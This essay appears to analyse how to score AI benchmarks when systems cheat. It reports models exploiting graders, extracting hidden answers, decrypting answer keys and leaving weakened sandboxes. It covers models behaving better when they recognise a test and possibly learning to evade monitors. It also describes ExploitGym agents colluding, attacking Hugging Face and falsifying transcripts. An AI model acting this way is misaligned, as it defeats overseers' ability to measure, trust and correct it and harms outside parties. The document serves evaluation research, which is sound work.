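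The same symmetry applies to reading transcripts. Checking passes for cheating can only lower a score, and checking failures for broken tasks can only raise it. A team that does much more of one than the other will bias the score even if every decision is correct.

Leaving out unfinished runs can be just as misleading. Engadget reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, "solved every run it finished" on AISI's network. How impressive this is depends on how many runs it did not finish, and why. If a hypothetical system solves eight of 12 runs and the other four reach the spending limit, it has solved 100% of its finished runs but only 67% of all runs. The correct score for that budget is 67%. If a server fault had stopped the four runs instead, the evaluator would know only that the full result lay between 67% and 100%.

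### Three ways to count a cheated pass

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 45 honestly, fails 35 honestly and passes 20 by cheating. The evaluator can treat the 20 cheated passes in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Discard them | 45 / 80 | 56% |
| Count them as successes | 65 / 100 | 65% |

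The honest score depends on how many of the 20 tasks the system could have solved without cheating. If that share is *h*, then

honest score = 45 + 20*h*

If *h* is 10%, the honest score is 47%, close to the result of counting cheating as failure, and if *h* is 60%, the honest score is 57%, close to the result of discarding the attempts that cheated. Results from Dreadnode's hacking puzzles suggest that *h* can be high, because models that stopped cheating on them passed almost as many as before.

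Discarding looks neutral, but it assumes that *h* equals the pass rate on the other 80 tasks, which is 56%. This assumption fails if the system cheats mainly where honest work is difficult. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and all the cheating happens on the hard ones:

| Tasks | Honest passes | Honest failures | Cheated passes | Pass rate without the cheated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
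| 50 easy | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 50 hard | 5 | 25 | 20 | 17% |
| All 100 | 45 | 35 | 20 | 56% |

If the system would have solved 17% of the cheated tasks without cheating, the same rate as on the other hard tasks, its honest score is about 48%. Discarding the cheated tasks gives 56% because it removes 20 hard tasks and no easy ones, which makes the test easier.

An evaluator can reduce this bias by calculating the pass rate separately for easy and hard tasks and weighting each group by its original size. In the example, this gives the correct 48%. But the score will still be too high if the system cheated on the hardest of the hard tasks. The bias can also make a score too low. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, and discarding easy tasks lowers the pass rate.

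### From one number to a range

Without knowing *h*, the evaluator can say only that the honest score on these 100 attempts is between 45% and 65%. The economist Charles Manski developed this way of handling missing data, which reports the full range of values consistent with the evidence instead of assuming what the missing data would show.

The 100 tasks are also a sample, so the range needs room for sampling error at both ends. The standard error is about 5 points at each end. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 45% and adding 1.96 to 65% gives a range from about 35% to 74%. More tasks narrow it, but only up to a point:

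| Number of tasks | Range including sampling error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 35% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 42% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 44% to 66% |
| Unlimited | 45% to 65% |

The remaining 20 points come from not knowing what the system would have done without the shortcut. Testing it on more tasks with the same shortcut does not show this.

Missed cheating widens the range further, because some of the 45 apparently honest passes may be false. If people have confirmed all 20 flagged cases and the detector catches a share *s* of cheated passes, the true number of cheated passes is about 20/*s*, and the floor is 65 − 20/*s*. If the detector catches 80% of them, there are about 25 cheated passes and the floor is 40%, or about 30% after allowing for sampling error. If it catches only half, there are about 40 and the floor is 25%. The ceiling stays at 65%, since the system might have solved all the same tasks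 without cheating.

Failed attempts to cheat raise the ceiling instead. If five of the 35 failures were unsuccessful attempts to cheat, the system might have passed those tasks without cheating, so the ceiling rises to 70%.

### Rerunning the cheated tasks

A small rerun can narrow this range considerably. Suppose the evaluator deletes the exposed answers from the 20 cheated tasks and runs them again, and the system passes six. The estimate for *h* is then 30%, which gives a score of 51%. With 20 attempts, *h* has a standard error of about 10 points, but it affects only a fifth of the total, so it contributes a standard error of about two points to the score. The rerun therefore reduces the 20-point range to a margin of about four points on each side of 51%. If the evaluator wants to make a claim about other tasks, the ordinary sampling error still applies.

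This works only if the repaired tasks are as hard as before and the system does not find a new shortcut. If the repair changes the difficulty, the evaluator also has to rerun other systems.

Changing the instructions is sometimes enough to stop the cheating, and it nearly was for GPT-6 Astra on CheatBench. New instructions may also change how a system works on tasks where it had not cheated, so the evaluator should rerun the whole test. Reviewers also have to check the new transcripts, because some models ignore such instructions.

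### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to choose between the three treatments in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs and using prohibited strategies as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

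METR reports ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to attempt it, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, and does not describe how long a system can work unattended. The three treatments gave very different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol:

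| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The lowest estimate is about the same as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. The choice of treatment changed the score by 20 points in the 100-attempt example, but here it changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

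Time horizons are so sensitive because small changes in the pass rate on long tasks can move the crossing point a long way. Suppose a system passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and the evaluator draws METR's type of curve through that point and the pass rate on eight-hour tasks:

| Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 55% | 11 hours |
| 65% | 43 hours |
| 70% | 210 hours |

These figures are invented, but they show how a 15-point difference on one group of tasks can multiply the horizon by almost 20. At 70%, the curve falls so slowly that it reaches 50% far beyond any task in the test.

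METR's suite has few long tasks to correct the curve. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the estimate of over 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate of 71 hours depends heavily on extrapolation from shorter ones. Its interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

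The 11.3-hour estimate looks better, but it depends on the assumptions that METR found nearly all the cheating and that the model could not have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. METR therefore did not call any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

### What METR's intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its own data, recalculates the horizon for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, given one treatment of cheating. It does not cover the choice of treatment, so the interval of 5 to 40 hours is not a 95% range for the model's horizon without cheating.

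The intervals were already wide for models that cheated less. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, where one or two extra passes raised the horizon significantly, and warns that developers train heavily on similar tasks. None of the three treatments would remove a gain from such training, because no single run contains cheating.

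METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. But if the estimates were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate could then be anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours, before considering cheating. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

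The score also depends on the assumed curve relating human completion time to difficulty for AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost linearly elsewhere, and the more flexible curve predicted results better. It makes better use of the existing data but cannot replace missing results on long tasks.

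METR used other evidence to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. Benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Relying on the trend resembles shrinkage, since it treats a result far outside the usual range as probably an error. This is reasonable for most new models, but it works poorly for detecting the first model that breaks the trend. Gaming may also have inflated the scores OpenAI shared.

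A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The measurement problem continued after this model. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

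### Should cheating count as failure?

Counting cheated tasks as failures, rather than discarding them, removes the reward for cheating and bases every system's score on the same tasks. In the 100-attempt example, suppose the system also cheated on the 35 tasks it had failed. Discarding all the cheated tasks would leave 45 passes out of 45, so a system that cheated whenever it was stuck would get a perfect score.

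The resulting scores are still not fully comparable, because two systems with the same honest score will get different results if one cheats on tasks it could have solved and the other doesn't. Cheating rates on CheatBench range from about 11% to 78%, so this difference could be large. The lower score may suit a buyer who has no use for work that breaks the rules, but a test can exaggerate how often a system breaks them in practice. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's category covers more than cheating, and everyday tasks are less likely than test tasks to contain a tempting shortcut.

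In a danger assessment, counting cheating as failure can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a regulator restricts systems that pass at least 60% of the tasks in the example. The published score would be 45%, although the honest score could be as high as 65%. Counting cheating as failure also weakens deterrence here, because a developer that wants to stay below the threshold benefits when its system cheats.

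Some cheating is itself evidence of dangerous ability. A system that exploits a flaw in the test software to read a hidden answer file has shown hacking skill, even if it has not shown that it can do the assigned task. Counting the exploit as a pass would confuse the two skills, since a real target would not have an answer file to steal. The evaluator should instead report the exploit as a separate finding.

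The best treatment therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. A leaderboard can count cheating as failure, because its main purpose is to compare systems without rewarding shortcuts. A safety evaluator should use the top of the range until a rerun shows that the honest score is lower. In the example, the top is 74% including sampling error, so the evaluator would need to test further if the threshold were 60%, but not if it were 80%. Publishing the numbers of honest passes, honest failures and cheated passes lets readers calculate the score that suits their purpose.

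### Adjusting for length and style

An evaluator can rerun a task on which a model cheated, but some gaming affects almost every answer a little. For example, AI judges and human voters tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's score by training it to write more. Evaluators can correct for this by estimating how much length contributes to the score and subtracting that amount.

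AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted an equation of roughly this form to the judge's decisions:

log-odds of winning = model effect + length effect + instruction effect

The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. The researchers set this effect to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If extra length contributes 0.30 of that, removing it leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%.

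Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling the baseline model to be either concise or verbose, which did not change its underlying ability. Its unadjusted win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its adjusted rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment narrowed the range by about three-quarters and brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's.

LMArena's *Does Style Matter?* (2024) introduced a similar correction, called style control, which adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

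Such adjustments can remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary step or a useful warning, and the equation cannot fully separate that benefit from padding. The adjustments also miss any feature that nobody thought to measure. LMArena, for example, later developed another correction for emojis and emotional tone, which also influenced voters.

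Style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, can leave much of a model's advantage in place. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta optimised for conversation ranked second on the Arena without style control and fifth with it, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The two versions may have differed in real ability, so the ranks do not measure the gain from gaming exactly, but they suggest that most of the special version's advantage came from something other than length and formatting.

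*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) exposed a more basic weakness. Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same fixed reply to every instruction, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. The reply imitated the structure of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. The length correction could not remove the gain because the reply did not win by being long. This was a researchers' demonstration and does not show that any developer gamed the adjusted scores in this way.

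## When the system recognises or alters the test it is taking

A system may notice that it is in a test and behave better than it would in real use, or it may change the files, feedback or grader that produce its score. The resulting error depends on how well the system recognises tests or how much of the test it can reach. Because this differs between systems, the evaluator can't correct the error by subtracting the same amount from every score.

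### Why repetition does not help

Researchers call a system's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant system could recognise every test and still get an accurate score.

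Suppose a system recognises a share *q* of its test runs. It cheats at a rate c₁ when it recognises the test and c₀ when it does not. Its measured cheating rate is

measured rate = q × c₁ + (1 − q) × c₀

If the system never mistakes ordinary work for a test, its rate at work is c₀, and the test understates that rate by q(c₀ − c₁). Here are three invented systems:

| System | Test runs it recognises | Cheating when it recognises the test | Cheating when it does not | Measured rate | Rate at work |
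|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 2% | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| F | 90% | 2% | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| G | 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

F and G look equally honest in the test, but F cheats nearly seven times as often in real use. After 1,000 test runs of F, the usual 95% interval for its cheating rate would be about 4% to 7%, and further runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

Tampering with the grader has a similar effect on a test of ability. A system that honestly solves 50% of tasks and changes the verdict to a pass in 80% of its runs scores 90%. Repeating the test does not remove that gain, just as it did not remove the gain from System B's answer file.

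### One added line

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with a honeypot, a test environment that contains a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

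The line therefore removed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating in this honeypot and almost none of Fable 5.1's. This is direct evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change its behaviour. It does not show how often the model recognises a test unaided, because the line revealed that this was a test. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated in a third of runs, either because it did not recognise the honeypot or despite recognising it.

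The line may also have worked as an instruction. A system told that its behaviour is being measured may conclude that the shortcut is unwelcome, much as GPT-6 Astra mostly stopped cheating on CheatBench when prompted to do its own work. An evaluator could separate the two effects by trying one line that mentions a test of something else, such as speed, and another that forbids shortcuts without mentioning a test.

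peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days. The runs were expensive, so the experiment covered a single change to the prompt, in an environment where Fable 5.2 was already known to cheat. The post also describes the line as very obvious and very unlike what the model normally sees. Its original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice became less sure of that description, pointing readers to a comment by Tim Hua, and changed the title.

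Fable 5.2 also did unusually well on a larger set of honeypots that peralice is developing into a benchmark. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Nearly all of its cheating occurred in two environments. At first, peralice suspected that the grader had wrongly flagged those runs, because the model's explanations of its solutions sounded honest. But a closer look showed that the numbers Fable 5.2 claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code, and different enough to make the explanations false in a way that mattered.

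As a control, peralice chose a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with known grading flaws that was not designed as a honeypot, and raised the target score so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. peralice concludes from these results that Fable 5.2 seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. One control task is weak evidence for such a broad comparison, but it is a reason to doubt that the low honeypot rate applies to other work.

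### Recognising a particular benchmark

Recognising a test can also lead a system to the answers. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark for finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6's runs on it earlier in 2026 and found that some answers had come from leaked copies of the benchmark. In two cases, according to the passage quoted in chatainews' *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), the model "independently hypothesized that it was being evaluated", identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic believed this was the first documented case of its kind.

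flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* dismisses the account as disinformation. The criticism of the word "decrypted" is fair, since The Decoder reports that the password was in publicly accessible code. But the ease of decryption doesn't explain how the model knew what to look for. According to The Decoder, it first became suspicious because of the question's unusual structure, and only then identified the benchmark.

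The effect on the score was small. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, samsen-knowledge's summary of the study, reports nine ordinary leaks and two cases of recognition among 1,266 problems. These 11 problems added less than one point to the model's score, and the two cases of recognition added less than 0.2 points, even if the model would have failed all 11 without the leaked answers.

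The same summary reports a rate of unintended solutions of 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent, and attributes the difference to more searching. On 1,266 problems, those rates correspond to about 11 cases and 3, so the ratio is uncertain. If that explanation is right, this kind of error grows as the evaluator gives the system more resources. One of the two cases in which the system recognised the test used 40.5 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have cut that run short.

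### From less detected cheating to more honesty

When a new model cheats less in tests, it is tempting to conclude that the developer has made it more honest. Anthropic's tests of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, provide a good example. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or credentials placed outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, in more than 1,800 scenarios:

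| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The conclusion that Mythos 5.2 is more honest than Mythos 5.1 needs four premises:

1. The fall in detected cheating is too large to be noise.
2. Actual cheating in the tests fell too.
3. The system cheated less because it was less willing to cheat, and not because it had less need or less opportunity.
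4. The system is as honest outside tests as it is in them.

The 18-point fall is too large to be noise. If the 1,800 scenarios were independent, the standard errors would be about 1 point for Mythos 5.1 and 0.4 points for Mythos 5.2. Some scenarios are probably similar to each other, which would make the true standard errors larger, but even errors several times larger would not explain the fall.

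Detected cheating can fall because systems cheat less or because the detector misses more. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its detected cheating rates as lower bounds, which can fall while the true rate stays the same. If a system keeps cheating in 20% of runs but the detector catches 40% of those runs instead of 80%, the detected rate halves from 16% to 8%. This could happen when a new model explains its cheating more convincingly, as Fable 5.2 briefly did to peralice. The risk is probably smaller in the sandbox tests, because evaluators can log the use of an outside file or credential.

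A system may also cheat less because the tasks have become easier for it. This cannot explain much of the fall in cheating in the sandbox tests, because most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. A change in the prompts could also lower the cheating rate, so the comparison is fair only if every model received the same prompts.

The weakest premise is that a model that is honest in tests will also be honest in other work. Anthropic found that both new models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. It says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, so it also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the models' internal workings.

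Anthropic has published a more direct measure of awareness. In a separate audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts reached this level for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic does not report the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

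A rough calculation suggests that greater awareness does not fully explain the fall in the sandbox tests. Suppose the audit shares applied there too and that neither Mythos model ever left the sandbox when it recognised a test. Mythos 5.1's 21% would then come entirely from the 65% of runs it did not recognise, giving a rate of 32% in those runs. If that rate stayed the same while recognition rose to 43%, the measured rate would fall only to 18%, but the actual figure was 3.1%. Opus 5.5 also had almost the same awareness share as Mythos 5.1 but left the sandbox about one-sixth as often.

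This is some evidence that the models' willingness to leave the sandbox really changed. However, the models may have recognised the sandbox tests much more often than the audit scenarios, because a task that can be solved only through an obvious gap in the sandbox's restrictions may look more like a trap than an ordinary conversation does. If Mythos 5.2 recognised over 90% of the sandbox tests, recognition alone could explain its score.

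### Two explanations that predict the same result

Without such extra evidence, a fall in cheating cannot distinguish greater honesty from better recognition of tests. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change according to how strongly each predicted the observation:

odds after = odds before × P(fall | more honest) / P(fall | better at recognising tests)

If the fall were 90% likely under both explanations, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay the same. The following invented example includes a third possibility, that nothing relevant changed and the fall was due to chance.

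| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of seeing the fall | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More honest | 40% | 90% | 49% |
| Better at recognising tests | 40% | 90% | 49% |
| No change | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The evaluator has slightly more reason than before to believe that the system became more honest, but only because the fall nearly ruled out luck. It is still just as likely that the system became better at recognising the test, as it was before the test. A hundred more tests of the same kind would not show which explanation is right if both predicted the results equally well.

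An evaluator needs an experiment whose likely result differs between the two explanations. One option is to suppress the system's recognition of the test and see whether the cheating returns. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the cheating has a 10% chance of returning if the system is more honest and a 70% chance if it is better at recognising tests. If the cheating returns, better recognition becomes 7 times as likely as greater honesty. If it does not, greater honesty becomes 3 times as likely as better recognition (90% against 30%).

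Anthropic tried suppressing test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of cases, far more often than its predecessors. Anthropic's researchers identified internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content and weakened them while the model worked. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the improvement.

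Honesty and recognition can therefore both contribute to the same fall. The weakened patterns may also do more than represent tests, so if misbehaviour rises after researchers weaken a pattern for "suspicious content", the model may simply have become less careful. Weakening unrelated patterns by the same amount would show how much damage the method does by itself.

Recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour without the model intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that it might simply remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. A customer whose work contains no such reminder would still get the worse behaviour.

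Evaluators can also test systems on work that does not look like a test. The flawed Terminal-Bench task was a small step towards this, although systems can still recognise a public benchmark task. Records of ordinary use are closer to what evaluators want to measure. If cheating declines equally in honeypots and in real work, greater honesty is the better explanation, provided that the detector works equally well on both. If it declines only in honeypots, the system has probably become better at recognising them, or at least its new restraint does not extend to ordinary work.

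### When fewer faults are a warning

A fall in visible misbehaviour can be evidence of a hidden problem. METR raised this possibility after its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. METR found it reassuring that the cheating and concealment were fairly overt and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

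A sudden, near-total disappearance of faults is grounds for suspicion if it is more likely when a system has learned to hide them than when it has become honest. If those chances are 60% and 20%, Bayes' rule turns even starting odds into 3 to 1 in favour of hiding. The chances depend on how the developer trained the system. Penalising a model whenever its recorded reasoning mentions cheating might teach it either to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the model's reasoning.

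Many visible faults show that a model behaves badly, but they also give some assurance that the developer can see bad behaviour. Few visible faults are good news about the model only if the developer has independent evidence that it would have seen more if they existed. One objection is that both results then count against the model, but they raise different concerns, the first about how the model behaves and the second about whether the developer can see it. By Bayes' rule, if a lack of visible faults makes it more likely that the model is hiding bad behaviour, their presence must make it less likely.

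METR doubts that ordinary testing before release can settle whether a model has learned to avoid monitors, and says that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An outside evaluator who sees only a low cheating rate should therefore treat it as unexplained until there is evidence of how the developer achieved it.

### Changing what produces the score

A system that tampers with a test can act directly on the score, so it does not need to hide its intentions from the evaluator's honeypots. Shao and colleagues distinguish scoring, which gives credit, from verification, which provides evidence that the system earned the credit in the intended way. A system that can edit the grader's files controls the credit, and if it can also edit the records of its run, it controls the evidence too.

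Less obviously, if a test reports a score after each attempt, a system can use many attempts to infer the hidden answer. Shao and colleagues mention that EdgeBench's developers saw this while building that benchmark, which also tests agents. The system may break no rule, since using feedback is a normal way to improve one's work, but the score then measures how much the feedback revealed.

In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skill by having each agent break into a piece of software through a particular vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on the hosting site Hugging Face.

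The Decoder, citing OpenAI, reported early on that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, investigating with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked. Within hours of first making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the expected answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Many of them could not have done so, because the benchmark's makers had unintentionally included impossible tasks.

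As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their behaviour depended on what they believed about the test, as it does when a system suspects a honeypot, though here the belief was wrong. Believing in the check may have prevented some false passes, but it also gave the agents a reason to attempt something far worse than copying an answer.

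The agents' motive affects which remedy would work. Better protection for the answer key would have done little, because the agents could already generate the answers. Removing the impossible tasks would have given more agents an honest way to succeed, and keeping the scorer and its records out of reach would have limited the damage from the others. This is one reason METR urged developers, shortly after the attack became public, to investigate the motives behind such incidents as well as the technical failures.

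METR's account of the motive is provisional. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and mainly examined one week of activity. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some communication was missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The reasoning recorded in the transcripts is good evidence of what the agents under investigation discussed, but it may not reveal everything that drove them.

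The most troubling finding for measurement is that transcripts can be false. Agents tried to alter what the scorer would see of their work, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in some places, though always on a small scale. If a system can change the record, neither reviewing transcripts nor estimating a detector's sensitivity is reliable, because the system may have altered the cases that matter most.

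In the earlier example of 100 attempts, reviewers confirmed cheating in 20 of the 65 passes. If altered records lowered the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 31%, all 65 passes could have involved cheating, and the lowest possible honest score would fall from 40% to zero. To rule out such alteration, the evaluator needs a record made by equipment that the system cannot reach.

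## When the system helps write, run or grade its own test

Keeping test equipment out of a system's reach during a run protects the record only if the system did not help build that equipment. Developers now use their models to write test tasks, repair evaluation software and grade answers, sometimes in tests of the same model or its successor. Developers ask for this help, so it differs from tampering with a grader during a run, but the model's mistakes still enter the test and affect some systems more than others.

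Two hypothetical systems, H and K, come from different model families (a family is one developer's line of related models). On a faultless test, each would be right 60% of the time. In the examples below, H or a closely related model helps make the test, and K does not.

### Writing tasks and unit tests

A model that writes a question usually also writes the answer the grader will accept. If the model is mistaken about the subject, the mistake goes into the answer key, and the model will probably repeat it when it takes the test.

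Suppose system H writes a test of 100 questions and gets the answer key wrong on ten. When H later takes the test, it gives the same ten wrong answers, and the grader accepts them. Another system, K, answers six of those ten correctly but gets no credit for any of the ten.

| | Correct answers on the 90 sound questions | Credit on the ten faulty ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60 | 10 | 70 |
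| K | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The test shows a 16-point gap between two equally able systems. H gave the answers it would have given anyway, so it did not exploit the test, and its ten extra points are a fixed test error. They become a gain from gaming if H's developer chooses H as the test's author because this raises H's score.

Missing tests are harder to find than incorrect ones. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs. A model that treats 1900 as a leap year will write calendar code that mishandles that year, and its unit tests will probably not include it, so the faulty code passes. A person who reviews the tests one at a time will approve them all, because each is correct. A system could also leave out the same test deliberately to hide a weakness, and the reviewer would see no difference.

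H may also score well on its own test because it really is better at the subject. To allow for this, the evaluator can have people write a comparable test and give both systems both tests:

author's advantage = (H − K on H's test) − (H − K on the human test)

If H leads by 16 points on its own test and by 5 on the human-written one, its advantage from writing the test is 11 points. This assumes the two tests cover the same topics. If H wrote mostly about topics it knows well, part of the 11 points reflects real skill in those topics, so people also need to check the answer key and compare the topics.

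### Selecting tasks by a system's failures

To build a hard benchmark, researchers can collect many tasks, run a current model on them, and keep the ones it fails. The model affects the test only through which tasks it fails, and the resulting measurement error usually lowers its score.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate tasks. H always passes 400 of them, never passes 200, and passes the other 400 half the time, so it averages 60% overall. In one run it fails about 400 tasks: the 200 it never passes and about 200 that it passes half the time. Those 400 become the benchmark. When H takes the benchmark, it passes about half of the second 200, so it scores about 25%.

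K's score depends on how much its weaknesses overlap with H's. If they are unrelated, K still passes 60% of the tasks, and H appears 35 points worse than an equally able rival. If they are identical, K also scores 25%. Further reruns do not remove the gap, because the first rerun already removed the effect of H's bad luck, and the rest of its loss comes from tasks chosen for its weaknesses. Selecting tasks with models outside the comparison avoids the direct penalty, but a close relative of one of those models would still be penalized.

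None of this requires intent, but a system that did intend to influence the selection could fail tasks it can solve. The people selecting tasks would keep those as hard ones, and the system could pass them later.

The same bias can affect benchmark repairs. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it examined problems that its own model o3 often failed. Such an audit finds faults that lower o3's score but misses faults in the problems o3 passes, including any that lower only rival models' scores. OpenAI used the findings to argue for abandoning the benchmark, so no repaired version favoured its model.

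### Maintaining the evaluation software

A model that debugs evaluation software usually starts from runs that went wrong, so it tends to fix bugs that lower the score and miss bugs that raise it. This raises the score, just as checking only failed runs for broken tasks does.

A human engineer who looked only at failures would make the same mistake. But H can also introduce errors specific to it. If H misunderstands a task, it may change the grader to fit its misunderstanding. And software that H debugs only on its own runs will work best for systems with H's habits. If K writes numbers in a format that never came up in H's runs, the grader may reject correct answers.

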